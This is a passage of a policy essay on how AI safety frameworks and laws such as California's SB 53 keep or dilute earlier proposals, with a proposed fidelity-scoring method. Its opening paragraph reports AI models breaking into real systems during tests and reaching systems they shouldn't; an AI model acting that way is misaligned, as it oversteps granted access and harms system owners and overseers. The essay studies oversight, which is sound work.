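The break-in at Hugging Face also shows why compliance is an incomplete measure of safety. Beforehand, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. Nothing in its account shows that this breached its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. So two of the companies with the fullest frameworks had the kind of accident that frameworks are meant to prevent.

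The frameworks may still be useful. Without them there might have been more break-ins, and OpenAI might have had no category ready for a model like Astra. Their effect is even less certain for biological weapons, because Anthropic couldn't establish how much its models would help an attacker without safeguards, so it can't say how much risk the safeguards remove.

Outsiders could more easily measure some effects, such as how often testers get past a company's safeguards, how long the company takes to notice an intrusion, and how many of its models reach systems they shouldn't. These measures would be closer than a count of published frameworks to the verified results that aid donors could pay for, though they would still provide little information about rare catastrophes.

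### How an empty promise can become binding

A promise that changes nothing at first may change behavior later. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink describe how this happened with repressive governments. Such a government first denies that its treatment of citizens is anyone else's business. Under pressure, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners or signing an agreement it doesn't intend to keep. Its opponents then cite the agreement, and the government ends up arguing about whether it has complied instead of whether the rules apply. It may later write the rules into law, and eventually follow them.

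Czechoslovakia's communist government, for instance, signed the Helsinki accords of 1975, which included a section on human rights. Less than two years later, dissidents founded Charter 77 and cited the accords against the government. It persecuted them for years, so signing was not enough to make it respect those rights. The process depends on continued pressure from people at home and abroad, and it can stall once a government has made concessions.

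*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, 2013) makes a related argument about companies. When managers announce ideals they don't yet meet, they give employees and critics a standard to hold them to. Demanding that companies speak only of what they have already achieved could therefore slow improvement. Anthropic's latest policy relies on this mechanism through a "roadmap" of nonbinding public goals on which the company will grade itself. By April 2026 it had met two of them. One was to launch some ambitious security projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic then set more detailed goals for those projects.

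The move from voluntary frameworks to law supports part of this argument. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's code asks its signatories for one. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform these rules and New York's, and Williams and Freund also see the frameworks as a foundation for them. A few companies began the practice voluntarily in 2023, and within about three years it became compulsory for some of them, faster than most human rights promises did. But Anthropic says it wanted such rules from the start, so this was hardly a case of critics holding a reluctant company to its promise.

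Some parts of the safety frameworks became more binding than others. American state law came to require companies to have thresholds, assess models against them and publish a framework. It did not make the promise to pause a general duty, and Anthropic weakened its own promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The EU code's rule on release comes closer to a general duty to pause, though companies set their own criteria for it.

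Legal force can also discourage ambition, because a company that must by law obey its own framework takes on more liability with each promise it adds. Anthropic now addresses legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose, and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Keeping two documents makes practical sense because laws differ from place to place. But the arrangement could let regulators enforce only the modest promises, while the company remains free to rewrite the ambitious ones.

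### How a visible promise can relieve pressure

The opposite view is that a framework does harm because it looks like a solution. Legislators who see that companies already have safety policies may turn to other problems, or may write the companies' existing practice into law and go no further. People have had this worry since such policies were first proposed. METR revised its 2023 proposal within a month, after readers feared that it presented the policies as a good substitute for regulation, and added that it didn't intend them as one.

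Experiments on environmental regulation suggest that the effect is real. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The participants were responding to descriptions rather than voting on real bills, and people may fear AI companies more than polluters. Still, the Seoul commitments were broad and voluntary, like the programmes that had the strongest effect.

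American politics fits both accounts. Several states have acted, but Anthropic complained in February 2026 that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. The frameworks might have reassured Congress, but Anthropic's explanation, that political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, is at least as plausible.

Legislative records would help separate the two accounts. If frameworks lead to binding rules, sponsors of bills should cite them as proof that a duty is workable, and critics should quote companies' promises when arguing for stronger clauses. If frameworks relieve pressure, opponents should cite them as proof that no law is needed, and bills should stall or shrink after companies publish their frameworks. Researchers could also adapt the environmental experiments to AI by showing a company's framework to some legislators but not others, then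 asking both groups about the same bill.

The timing of revisions also helps show whether a promise is gaining force or serves mainly to reassure. A promise that is gaining force should hold or grow stricter as a model approaches the point where keeping it becomes burdensome, while one that serves mainly to reassure should loosen just before then. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI stopped some of its work when Astra neared its highest threshold, and Anthropic activated burdensome safeguards in 2025 before it was sure they were needed. But Anthropic also replaced its research threshold when it could barely rule out having crossed it. OpenAI's next framework will provide more evidence, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document just as its models began to reach the highest thresholds in it.

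## How to score an adopted idea that has been altered

METR counts xAI among the companies whose frameworks include capability thresholds, even though xAI only "may utilize" them. Measuring how much of an idea a policy has kept requires distinguishing a duty from an option. Researchers have several ways of comparing a policy with a proposal, but most do not make this distinction well.

### Four existing methods

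A component checklist, such as METR's comparison, divides an idea into parts and records which of them the adopted version contains. It is quick to make and easy for others to verify, and it shows which parts are missing. But it doesn't measure how well each part is done, so the flawed safety case for the Nimrod aircraft would have scored well on one.

Text-reuse studies compare wording. American state legislators often copy model bills drafted by interest groups, and *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess et al., 2016) describes software that finds the copies. A search engine first picks out bills that resemble a given text. An algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA then lines up each bill with the text and finds the best-matching passages, allowing for small gaps and substitutions. The software found more than 14,000 cases in which a state bill reused text from a model bill.

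Long matching passages are good evidence of where a text came from, because two drafters seldom write the same fifty words by chance. But they don't reliably show whether a rule has kept its force, because changing one word can remove a duty. If a model bill says "The developer shall obtain an independent evaluation before release" and a legislator changes "shall" to "may", eight of the nine words still match, a similarity of 89%, but the developer is no longer required to obtain the evaluation.

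Text measures can also make the opposite mistake and score a faithful rewording too low. "No company may put a model on the market until outside specialists have tested it" shares only the word "the" with the original sentence but keeps nearly all of the duty. Searching for "may" wouldn't help, because "No company may" is a prohibition.

Political scientists who study lobbying often measure preference attainment, meaning how close an outcome comes to what a group wanted. For example, the EU's final code of practice rejected the lobbying paper's requests on outside assessment and manipulation, so the paper scores zero on both.

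This method accounts for meaning, but it measures a group's success in getting what it asked for. A group can succeed because more powerful groups wanted the same thing, or seem to fail because it asked for twice what it hoped to get. The method also gives no extra weight to the demands an idea needs to work, unless the researcher adds it.

Expert graders also read for meaning, and would notice the missing "shall". *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for company frameworks, with 21 indicators to make them concrete and grades from A to F. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives similar grades to companies' overall safety work. No company scored above a C+ in the summer edition, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, followed by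 OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public material and on a survey that four of the companies didn't answer. Three of those four (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received an F. They may have deserved it, but the grade alone doesn't show how much of it is due to bad practice rather than missing information.

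### Studies that grade AI companies' promises

Two studies from 2025 combined a checklist with expert judgement and gave the same companies very different scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, beginning in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the exact original wording to avoid accusations of inventing promises. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

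*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written frameworks of twelve companies. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions about them. A company could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

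OpenAI scored 83% in the study by Wang and colleagues and 33% in the one by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic scored 80% and 34%. The studies used different evidence and different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared companies with loosely worded promises that the companies themselves had accepted, while Stelling and colleagues used what they call an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries with decades of practice. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a score of 100% would require in each study.

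When a promise doesn't apply to a company, it would be better to leave it out of the calculation than to count it as kept. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of that half got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

Scoring is also difficult when a company's actions contradict each other. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit constructive steps even when the company also undermined them. That rule is consistent, but it makes a high score easier to reach.

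Scorers also disagree with each other. Two members of Wang's team scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 76%. But two people awarding points by coin flip would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both scorers awarded points about as often as the team did in its final scores, their kappa was about 0.5, so they disagreed fairly often about what counted as keeping a promise. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a score.

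Publishing the individual scores lets readers catch errors. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With three indicators and sixteen companies, 48 points were available. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five earned all three points, so the total can't have exceeded ten points, or 20.8%, which rules out the 22.9% figure.

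In the framework study, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This is a weaker check than having two people score everything independently, because reviewers who have seen a score tend to be influenced by it. The team's organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The team discloses this and publishes the reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

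The newest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of company frameworks. Its codebook has six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or recommendation, and added. A change from "must" to "may" counts as weakening.

Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. This share depends partly on a coding rule that counts a commitment as weakened if it grew stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Zhu also compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. Companies failed to identify 64% of the significant changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. Under the strict standard, the figures were 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. A scorer who relies on a company's summary of its changes will therefore tend to overestimate how much has survived.

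A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 decisions individually. No second person coded the material independently. When the same model repeated the work three times, the runs agreed closely, at about 0.9 on a chance-corrected scale for the outcome codes, so the model applied the codebook consistently. However, all the runs could have misread a passage in the same way.

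### A procedure for scoring fidelity

A scorer can avoid many of these problems by making the important choices early and publishing them:

1. Name the baseline text and the purpose.
2. List the components of the baseline before reading the adopted version, and follow the baseline's own divisions where possible. Splitting one component into three would otherwise triple its influence on the score.
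3. Mark the essential components, give a reason for each, and set the weights.
4. Write the coding rule. A component is kept if the adopted text requires it with about the same scope and force. It is modified if the text requires it in a narrower or weaker form, or leaves its content to whoever must comply. It is absent if somebody could follow the text in full without doing it. Anything new is added.
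5. Have two people code the adopted text separately and quote the passage behind each decision.
6. Report how often they agreed before they discussed their answers, then settle the differences.
7. Calculate the score.
8. Record the policy's reach, legal force and practice separately.

The score is a weighted average, F = Σ(w_i × a_i) / Σw_i, where w_i is the weight of component i and a_i is 1 if the component is kept, 0.5 if it is modified and 0 if it is absent. F ranges from 0, when every component is absent, to 1, when every component is kept.

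Of the invented towns, Burford, which took only the name "living wage", scores 0. Carford, which took everything except the name, scores 1.

The formula leaves out added components because the baseline contains nothing to compare them with. The scorer should still list them, since a new exemption can undo a component that looks intact.

F excludes reach (how many developers or countries a policy covers), legal force (what happens to those who break it) and practice (what people do under it) for a different reason. Multiplying them into F could give a faithful law in one small country the same score as a weak law that covers the world, and a reader couldn't tell which law the score described.

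### The 2023 proposals and California's law

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* is best known for its definition of frontier AI, but most of it is about how to regulate such models. It can serve as a baseline for California's SB 53, whether or not the legislators worked from it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks of regulation and four safety standards:

- Standard-setting: a continuing process in which AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives develop safety standards that could later become law.
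- Visibility: ways for regulators to learn what developers are doing, such as compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Compliance: means of getting developers to follow the standards, from voluntary certification to fines and licences.
- Risk assessment: tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how reliably people can control it.
- Outside scrutiny: examination by independent experts, particularly before release, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
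- Release rules: standard protocols that match the restrictions on a model to its assessed risk. If a developer can't confidently reduce a severe risk, it doesn't release the model.
- Monitoring: fresh assessments after release, for example every three months, and tighter restrictions if a model proves more dangerous than it seemed.

Licensing, the paper's most controversial idea, is one option within the compliance component. Anderljung and colleagues considered it justified only for the riskiest activities and where other approaches seem inadequate. A law without licences can therefore still keep the compliance component.

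If the purpose is to stop developers from widely releasing models that pose severe risks to the public without adequate safeguards, four components look essential. Someone has to look for the danger (risk assessment), and someone with no stake in the launch has to check the findings (outside scrutiny). The findings have to affect the release decision (release rules), and developers need a reason to follow the rules (compliance). The other three components help, but a dangerous model could stay off the market without them.

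The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the decision to release a model and the use of third parties to assess risks. Before or at release, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

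Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

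The statute requires a developer to describe its approach, which leaves much of the content up to the developer. The developer must still assess risks, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But the definition doesn't mention outsiders, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it uses no outside assessors and then reporting that none took part.

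The table gives two readings of the law. The strict reading follows the coding rule literally, while the generous one resolves three doubtful cases in the law's favour.

| Component | What SB 53 does | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | Refers to standards made elsewhere but sets up no process for making them | 0 | 0.5 |
| Visibility | Requires published frameworks, reports on models and incidents, and whistleblower protection | 1 | 1 |
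| Compliance | Allows penalties, but mostly for breaking rules the developer wrote | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk assessment | Requires it, but the developer chooses the thresholds and methods | 0.5 | 1 |
| Outside scrutiny | Requires disclosure of whether it happened | 0 | 0.5 |
| Release rules | Makes developers write and follow their own | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring | Requires reports on incidents and on substantially modified models, but no regular reassessment | 0.5 | 0.5 |

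Some good arguments support the generous reading. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that methods for testing models were immature, so a law that leaves the methods open may be keeping the component as they meant it. Having to disclose that nobody outside the company tested a model may also embarrass some developers into hiring evaluators. And requiring developers to explain how they use national and international standards gives other bodies a reason to write them.

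The two readings agree on four of the seven components. Their agreement doesn't measure reliability, because the readings are deliberate opposites, not the work of independent coders. SB 53 also has provisions that match none of the seven components and so count as added, such as a plan for a public computing cluster and a ban on new local rules about catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

### How far the score moves

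With equal weights, the strict score is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 7 = 3/7, or about 0.43. The generous score is 4.5/7, or about 0.64.

If the four essential components get a weight of 3 and the others stay at 1, the weights add up to 15. In the strict reading, visibility contributes 1, monitoring 0.5, and compliance, risk assessment and release rules 1.5 each. The other two contribute nothing, for a total of 6/15, or 0.40. The generous reading gives 9.5/15, or 0.63. Both scores hardly change from those with equal weights.

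Scoring against a different purpose changes the scores more. California's legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency", and visibility is the obvious essential component for that purpose. If only visibility has a weight of 3, the strict score rises to 5/9 (0.56) and the generous score to 6.5/9 (0.72).

An average also lets a strong component make up for a missing one, which is a mistake if the missing one is essential. The scorer can cap F at 0.25 if any essential component is absent.

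| Scoring rule | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Triple weight for the four components essential to safe release | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| The same weights, with the cap | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Triple weight for visibility, essential to transparency | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The same law can therefore score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.72. Most of the cap's effect depends on whether a duty to disclose outside scrutiny counts as half of a duty to obtain it. If the generous reader changed only that code to 0, the score for safe release would fall from 0.63 to 0.53 before the cap and to 0.25 after it.

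The strict reading is better on that question. A law has not kept outside scrutiny, even in a weaker form, if a developer can obey it without giving any outsider access to its model. SB 53 is therefore a low-fidelity version of the 2023 proposals for the purpose of safe release. It does much better at keeping the government and the public informed about what developers are doing, which was its stated aim.

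The score is too coarse to show some of the changes made before the law was final. A California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments for internal use confidential. None of these would change a code in the strict column. An evaluator studying dilution should compare the drafts clause by clause, as with the EU's code of practice. The score does reflect larger losses. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required third-party audits. Adding such a requirement to the final law at full strength would raise its equally weighted strict score to 0.57 and lift the cap.

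SB 53's full duties reach only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but these include several of the world's leading ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Governor Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since followed. SB 53's legal force is real but limited, since the maximum penalty for a violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Evidence about practice will come partly from annual public incident reports, starting in January 2027, but these will be anonymous and aggregated, so they will show little about any one company.

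### Arbitrary weights and convenient essentials

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows whether outside scrutiny should count three times as much as monitoring, twice as much, or the same. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they are also a judgment about importance, and usually a less considered one.

A scorer can report the range of scores that reasonable weights produce. If each of the seven components may have any weight from 1 to 3, SB 53's strict score without the cap lies between 0.27 and 0.56, and its generous score between 0.56 and 0.77. In this example, the highest strict score is about the same as the lowest generous score. People who want to settle the disagreement between strict and generous readers should therefore spend more time on what the clauses require than on the weights.

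Weights matter even less when the scorer is comparing two versions of a policy. If one version does at least as well as the other on every component and better on at least one, it scores higher under any positive weights. For example, a version of SB 53 with compulsory outside evaluation and no other changes would score higher than the actual law. If each version is better on some components, the order may depend on the weights, and the scorer should say so instead of ranking one above the other.

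The cap of 0.25 is also arbitrary, and no experiment supports it over 0.1 or 0.4. It works best as a warning that an essential component is missing, which a scorer could state in words without capping the average.

A more serious objection is that people who care about the result will choose the essential components to get the one they want. Researchers who want credit for a law can decide, after reading it, that the parts it kept were the ones that mattered, and campaigners who dislike the law can decide the same about the parts it lost. Neither group has to be dishonest, because people easily persuade themselves that they always thought a component was secondary.

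Listing the components before the outcome exists is the best protection against manipulation, but it is impossible for old cases. Anyone scoring SB 53 now can look up what it contains, so the choice of four essential components above deserves some suspicion. Taking all seven components from the white paper's headings limits manipulation because the scorer can't omit one unnoticed. Scorers can also check the choice of essentials against the white paper, in which Anderljung and colleagues wrote that "at least" their three building blocks were needed and that the four standards were a minimum. By their account, all seven are essential, and the strict reading would hit the cap for two missing components instead of one.

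For past cases, a scorer could also ask people who know the field but haven't read the law to mark the essential components. Using a language model instead is riskier, because its training data may include the law. Another option is to have a supporter and a critic of the law each choose the essential components, then publish both scores. If the scores agree, there is much less reason to suspect bias.

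### A score for the Manchester Compact, fixed in advance

With Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI, a scorer can choose the components before anyone knows the outcome. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham called for an international agreement with four guardrails under Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the reach of bad actors.

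The announcement can be the baseline, and its core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, can be the purpose. Some of the wording is too loose to score as it stands. Almost any AI policy could claim to make AI a force for good, so the only part of the fourth guardrail worth scoring is keeping AI from bad actors. The second guardrail contains two duties that negotiators could easily separate. That leaves five components:

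| Component | Weight | Kept if governments agree that | Modified if governments agree that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2, essential | Developers must show that people can notice and stop a system that goes wrong | Developers must have controls but may decide for themselves what is enough |
| Openness about risks | 1 | Developers must tell governments and the public about severe risks | Developers must tell governments only |
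| Incident reports | 1 | Developers must report serious incidents by a set deadline | Developers must report them, with no deadline |
| Independent checks | 2, essential | Independent experts have a right to examine models and the developer's safeguards | Experts have a right to see documents but not to test models |
| Protection from misuse | 1 | Developers must meet a common standard for keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals | Developers must take measures of their own choosing |

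A component counts as absent if a government could comply fully with the text without requiring any developer to carry it out. Under this rule, a declaration that "recognises" the importance of human control, "encourages" openness and "welcomes" independent evaluation would score 0, even though a keyword search would find nearly all of Britain's proposal in it.

Suppose instead that governments agree to firm rules on openness and incident reports and to weaker versions of control and protection from misuse, but drop independent checks. The score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0 + 0.5) / 7, or 0.50, which the cap reduces to 0.25. British ministers could truthfully say that four of the five components had survived, but the score would be low because governments had left developers to judge their own safety.

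The table is more detailed than the announcement, which asks developers to be quick, for example, but sets no deadline. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Evaluators should publish their scoring sheet before the standards appear, then score the final text against the standards as a second baseline. If they replaced the first baseline with the second, the record would not show what Britain had given up in between. People who helped to write the standards should not do the coding. That would exclude, among others, the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, who was also a lead author of the 2023 white paper.

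Reach may matter as much as wording. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. The record of reach should therefore include whether both have signed, as well as how many governments have. Negotiators may have to weaken the text to get those signatures, and recording reach separately from wording would show what they gave up and what they gained.

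The compact's legal force will depend largely on what governments do afterwards. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An evaluator could choose a date now for checking what developers and governments have done, perhaps a year after any signing. They would then count how many leading developers had let independent experts examine their newest models, and how many signatories had made this a legal duty.

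## What altered adoption says about the original research

Researchers often treat the adoption of their ideas as evidence that the ideas are good. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, for instance, lists the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the regular AI safety summits among the AI safety community's recent successes. They suggest that the community has been persuasive. To conclude from them that its ideas are sound, we need an argument with two premises:

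1. Policymakers adopt ideas that they find sound.
2. Policymakers adopted this idea.

The conclusion is that adoption is evidence that an idea is sound, meaning that it would serve its stated purpose if carried out properly. The argument also depends on policymakers being reasonable judges. They can make mistakes, as long as they adopt sound ideas more often than unsound ones. The larger that difference, the stronger the evidence.

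### How well policymakers pick out what works

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Most trials tested a letter or email, such as one asking drivers to pay overdue fines. In 21 trials the team revised a message the city was already sending, and in the other 52 the message was new. Adoption should have been easy, because the messages were cheap and city staff had helped design them.

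The cities kept using the new message after 27% of the trials. The rate was 30% when the message had clearly worked and 25% when people had responded less well to it. If a trial had one of these two results, each equally likely, learning that the city adopted the message raises the probability that it had worked only from 50% to about 55% (30 / (30 + 25)). Cities adopted the messages with the largest effects about twice as often as those with the smallest (38% against 17%), but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance.

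A much better predictor was whether the city already sent a letter of that kind. Cities with an existing letter adopted the new version 67% of the time, compared with 12% for cities without one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia, since changing the words of a routine letter is easier than starting a new routine. AI proposals that fit into existing regulation probably have the same advantage, whether or not they are sound.

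Evidence sometimes persuades officials. In an experiment, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. But the letters were effective, so the experiment can't show whether mayors would have resisted an equally confident report about something useless.

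Letters to taxpayers are also less political than most laws. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied how 602 policies spread between American states. Until 2000, states mostly followed their neighbours, but since then the best predictor of adoption has been whether the same party controls the states that already have the policy. DellaVigna and Kim didn't know how well most of the policies worked, but where economists had estimated the effects, party politics had become more important for effective and ineffective policies alike.

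The first premise is therefore true only in a weak form. Policymakers may adopt sound ideas somewhat more often than unsound ones, but habit and party loyalty can easily matter more than soundness.

### When policymakers adopt only the label

The second premise fails when policymakers adopt only a label. The council of the invented town of Burford adopted only a phrase when it renamed its old minimum rate a "living wage". Even if the councillors were excellent judges of wage policy, we could learn nothing about the proposal from their decision, because they never put the proposal into effect.

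Labels also spread for reasons unrelated to the original research. The political scientists Daniel Béland and Robert Henry Cox describe some ideas as "coalition magnets", whose ambiguity attracts groups with different interests. "AI safety" has had some of this appeal, since one supporter could take it to mean preventing bias and another could take it to mean preventing catastrophe.

Ambiguous slogans don't always win support. In *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*, Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello compare two European Commission slogans. "Europe of Knowledge" helped persuade member states to cooperate on education, because each could see its own interests in it. "Solidarity" failed to unite them behind a new system for distributing asylum seekers, partly because they distrusted what the Commission would mean by it in practice. Two cases can only illustrate the theory,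 but in both, whether the slogan won support depended more on interests and trust than on whether the policy would work.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the distinction between label and substance matters. There are 100 sound ideas and 100 unsound ones, so the probability that a given idea is sound is 0.50 before any news about adoption. A sound idea has a 0.20 chance of adoption with its substance, a 0.50 chance of label-only uptake and a 0.30 chance of neither. For an unsound idea, the chances are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45.

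| What happens | Sound ideas | Unsound ideas | Probability that such an idea is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers adopt the substance | 20 | 5 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| They adopt only the label | 50 | 50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| They adopt neither | 30 | 45 | 30/75 = 0.40 |
| They adopt either the substance or only the label | 70 | 55 | 70/125 = 0.56 |

Only adoption with substance is evidence here, and it is good evidence. Counting label-only uptake as "adoption" too gives 0.56, hardly better than the starting point, because the 100 label-only cases far outnumber the 25 with substance.

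The 0.80 depends on the assumption that policymakers are four times as likely to adopt the substance of a sound idea as of an unsound one. If the ratio were only 1.2, as in the comparison of successful and unsuccessful letters, the result would be about 0.55. The result also depends on how many ideas are sound before adoption is considered. If only one in five were, adoption with substance would raise the probability that an idea is sound from 0.20 to 0.50.

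A second adoption adds much evidence only if the second government judges the idea for itself. Two independent adoptions with substance would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.94 (a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1). But New York copied California's definition of a frontier model nearly word for word, and states tend to follow their neighbours and political allies. If the second state copies the first, the probability stays at 0.80, where it was after one adoption.

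Label-only uptake is neutral in this example because it is equally common for sound and unsound ideas. It would count against an idea if officials tended to study unsound proposals, find that they don't work, and keep the popular name. If the chance of label-only uptake were 0.60 for unsound ideas and still 0.50 for sound ones, the probability of soundness would fall to 0.45. Governments do sometimes learn what to avoid by studying a policy. Stone cites Canada, which observed thirty years of strict American rules on endangered species and chose a more voluntary approach.

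Label-only uptake could also be slight evidence in favour of the original research, because companies have more reason to strip the substance from a rule that would restrain their industry than from one that wouldn't.

So an assessor should find out why the substance was lost. The drafters of the EU's code of practice relaxed the duty to publish model reports after complaints about burden and legal scope, which provide little evidence about whether publication makes AI safer. They also dropped a rule on sharing internal reports because they feared that legal departments would obstruct research into risks. That reason concerns whether the rule would work, so it counts somewhat against the rule.

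### Three ways of giving credit

Funders and universities also use adoption to decide how much credit researchers deserve. Izzi and Murray (2019) point out that most discussion of research impact assumes that uptake is good, so the worst possible outcome is no impact. Derrick and Benneworth (2019), in *Grimpact time to acknowledge the dark side of the impact agenda*, call this an "implicit optimism" and use the word "grimpact" for research that harms society.

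*Towards characterising negative impact* (Derrick, Faria and colleagues, 2018) takes its best-known case from a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which implied that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella was linked to autism. It reports that British vaccination rates fell to 80%, well below the 95% needed to protect the whole population, though it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the Wakefield paper. Parents who refused the vaccine were acting on roughly what that paper implied, so the message had reached them with high fidelity even though the research was wrong.

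Three rules for giving credit deal with such problems differently:

- Proportional credit equals the fidelity score, so a researcher gets half the credit if half the idea survives.
- Threshold credit also equals the fidelity score, but falls to zero below a set level, such as 0.5.
- Signed credit equals the effect of the adopted version and is negative if that version does harm.

Derrick and colleagues come close to the third rule when they argue that evaluators who reward researchers for benefits should apply the same ideals of accountability to harm.

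The next table applies the rules to four hard cases, again with invented figures. An effect of 1 means as much good as the original idea would have done if policymakers had adopted it in full.

| Case | Fidelity | Effect | Proportional | Threshold of 0.5 | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The altered version is better than the original | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The altered version gives false assurance | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
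| A government adopts the substance without the label or any acknowledgement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A hollow version gains substance years later | 0, then 0.8 | 0, then 0.8 | 0, then 0.8 | 0, then 0.8 | 0, then 0.8 |

Haddon-Cave proposed the "risk case" as a replacement for the safety case. AI researchers turned it into a separate team's challenge to the safety case, which may have improved the idea. If a regulator required this version and it worked better, the first two rules would penalise Haddon-Cave for the improvement. Under signed credit, the benefit would count, but Haddon-Cave would get all the credit for it, although other people made the change.

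False assurance is the strongest argument for signed credit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms sold investments built on extremely risky loans, and top credit ratings hid the danger. Without those ratings, buyers might have asked about the loans. An AI law could do similar harm if it required an "independent evaluation" but let developers choose an evaluator who never finds anything wrong. Proportional credit would reward whoever proposed such evaluations for the parts that survived, even if the public had become less careful.

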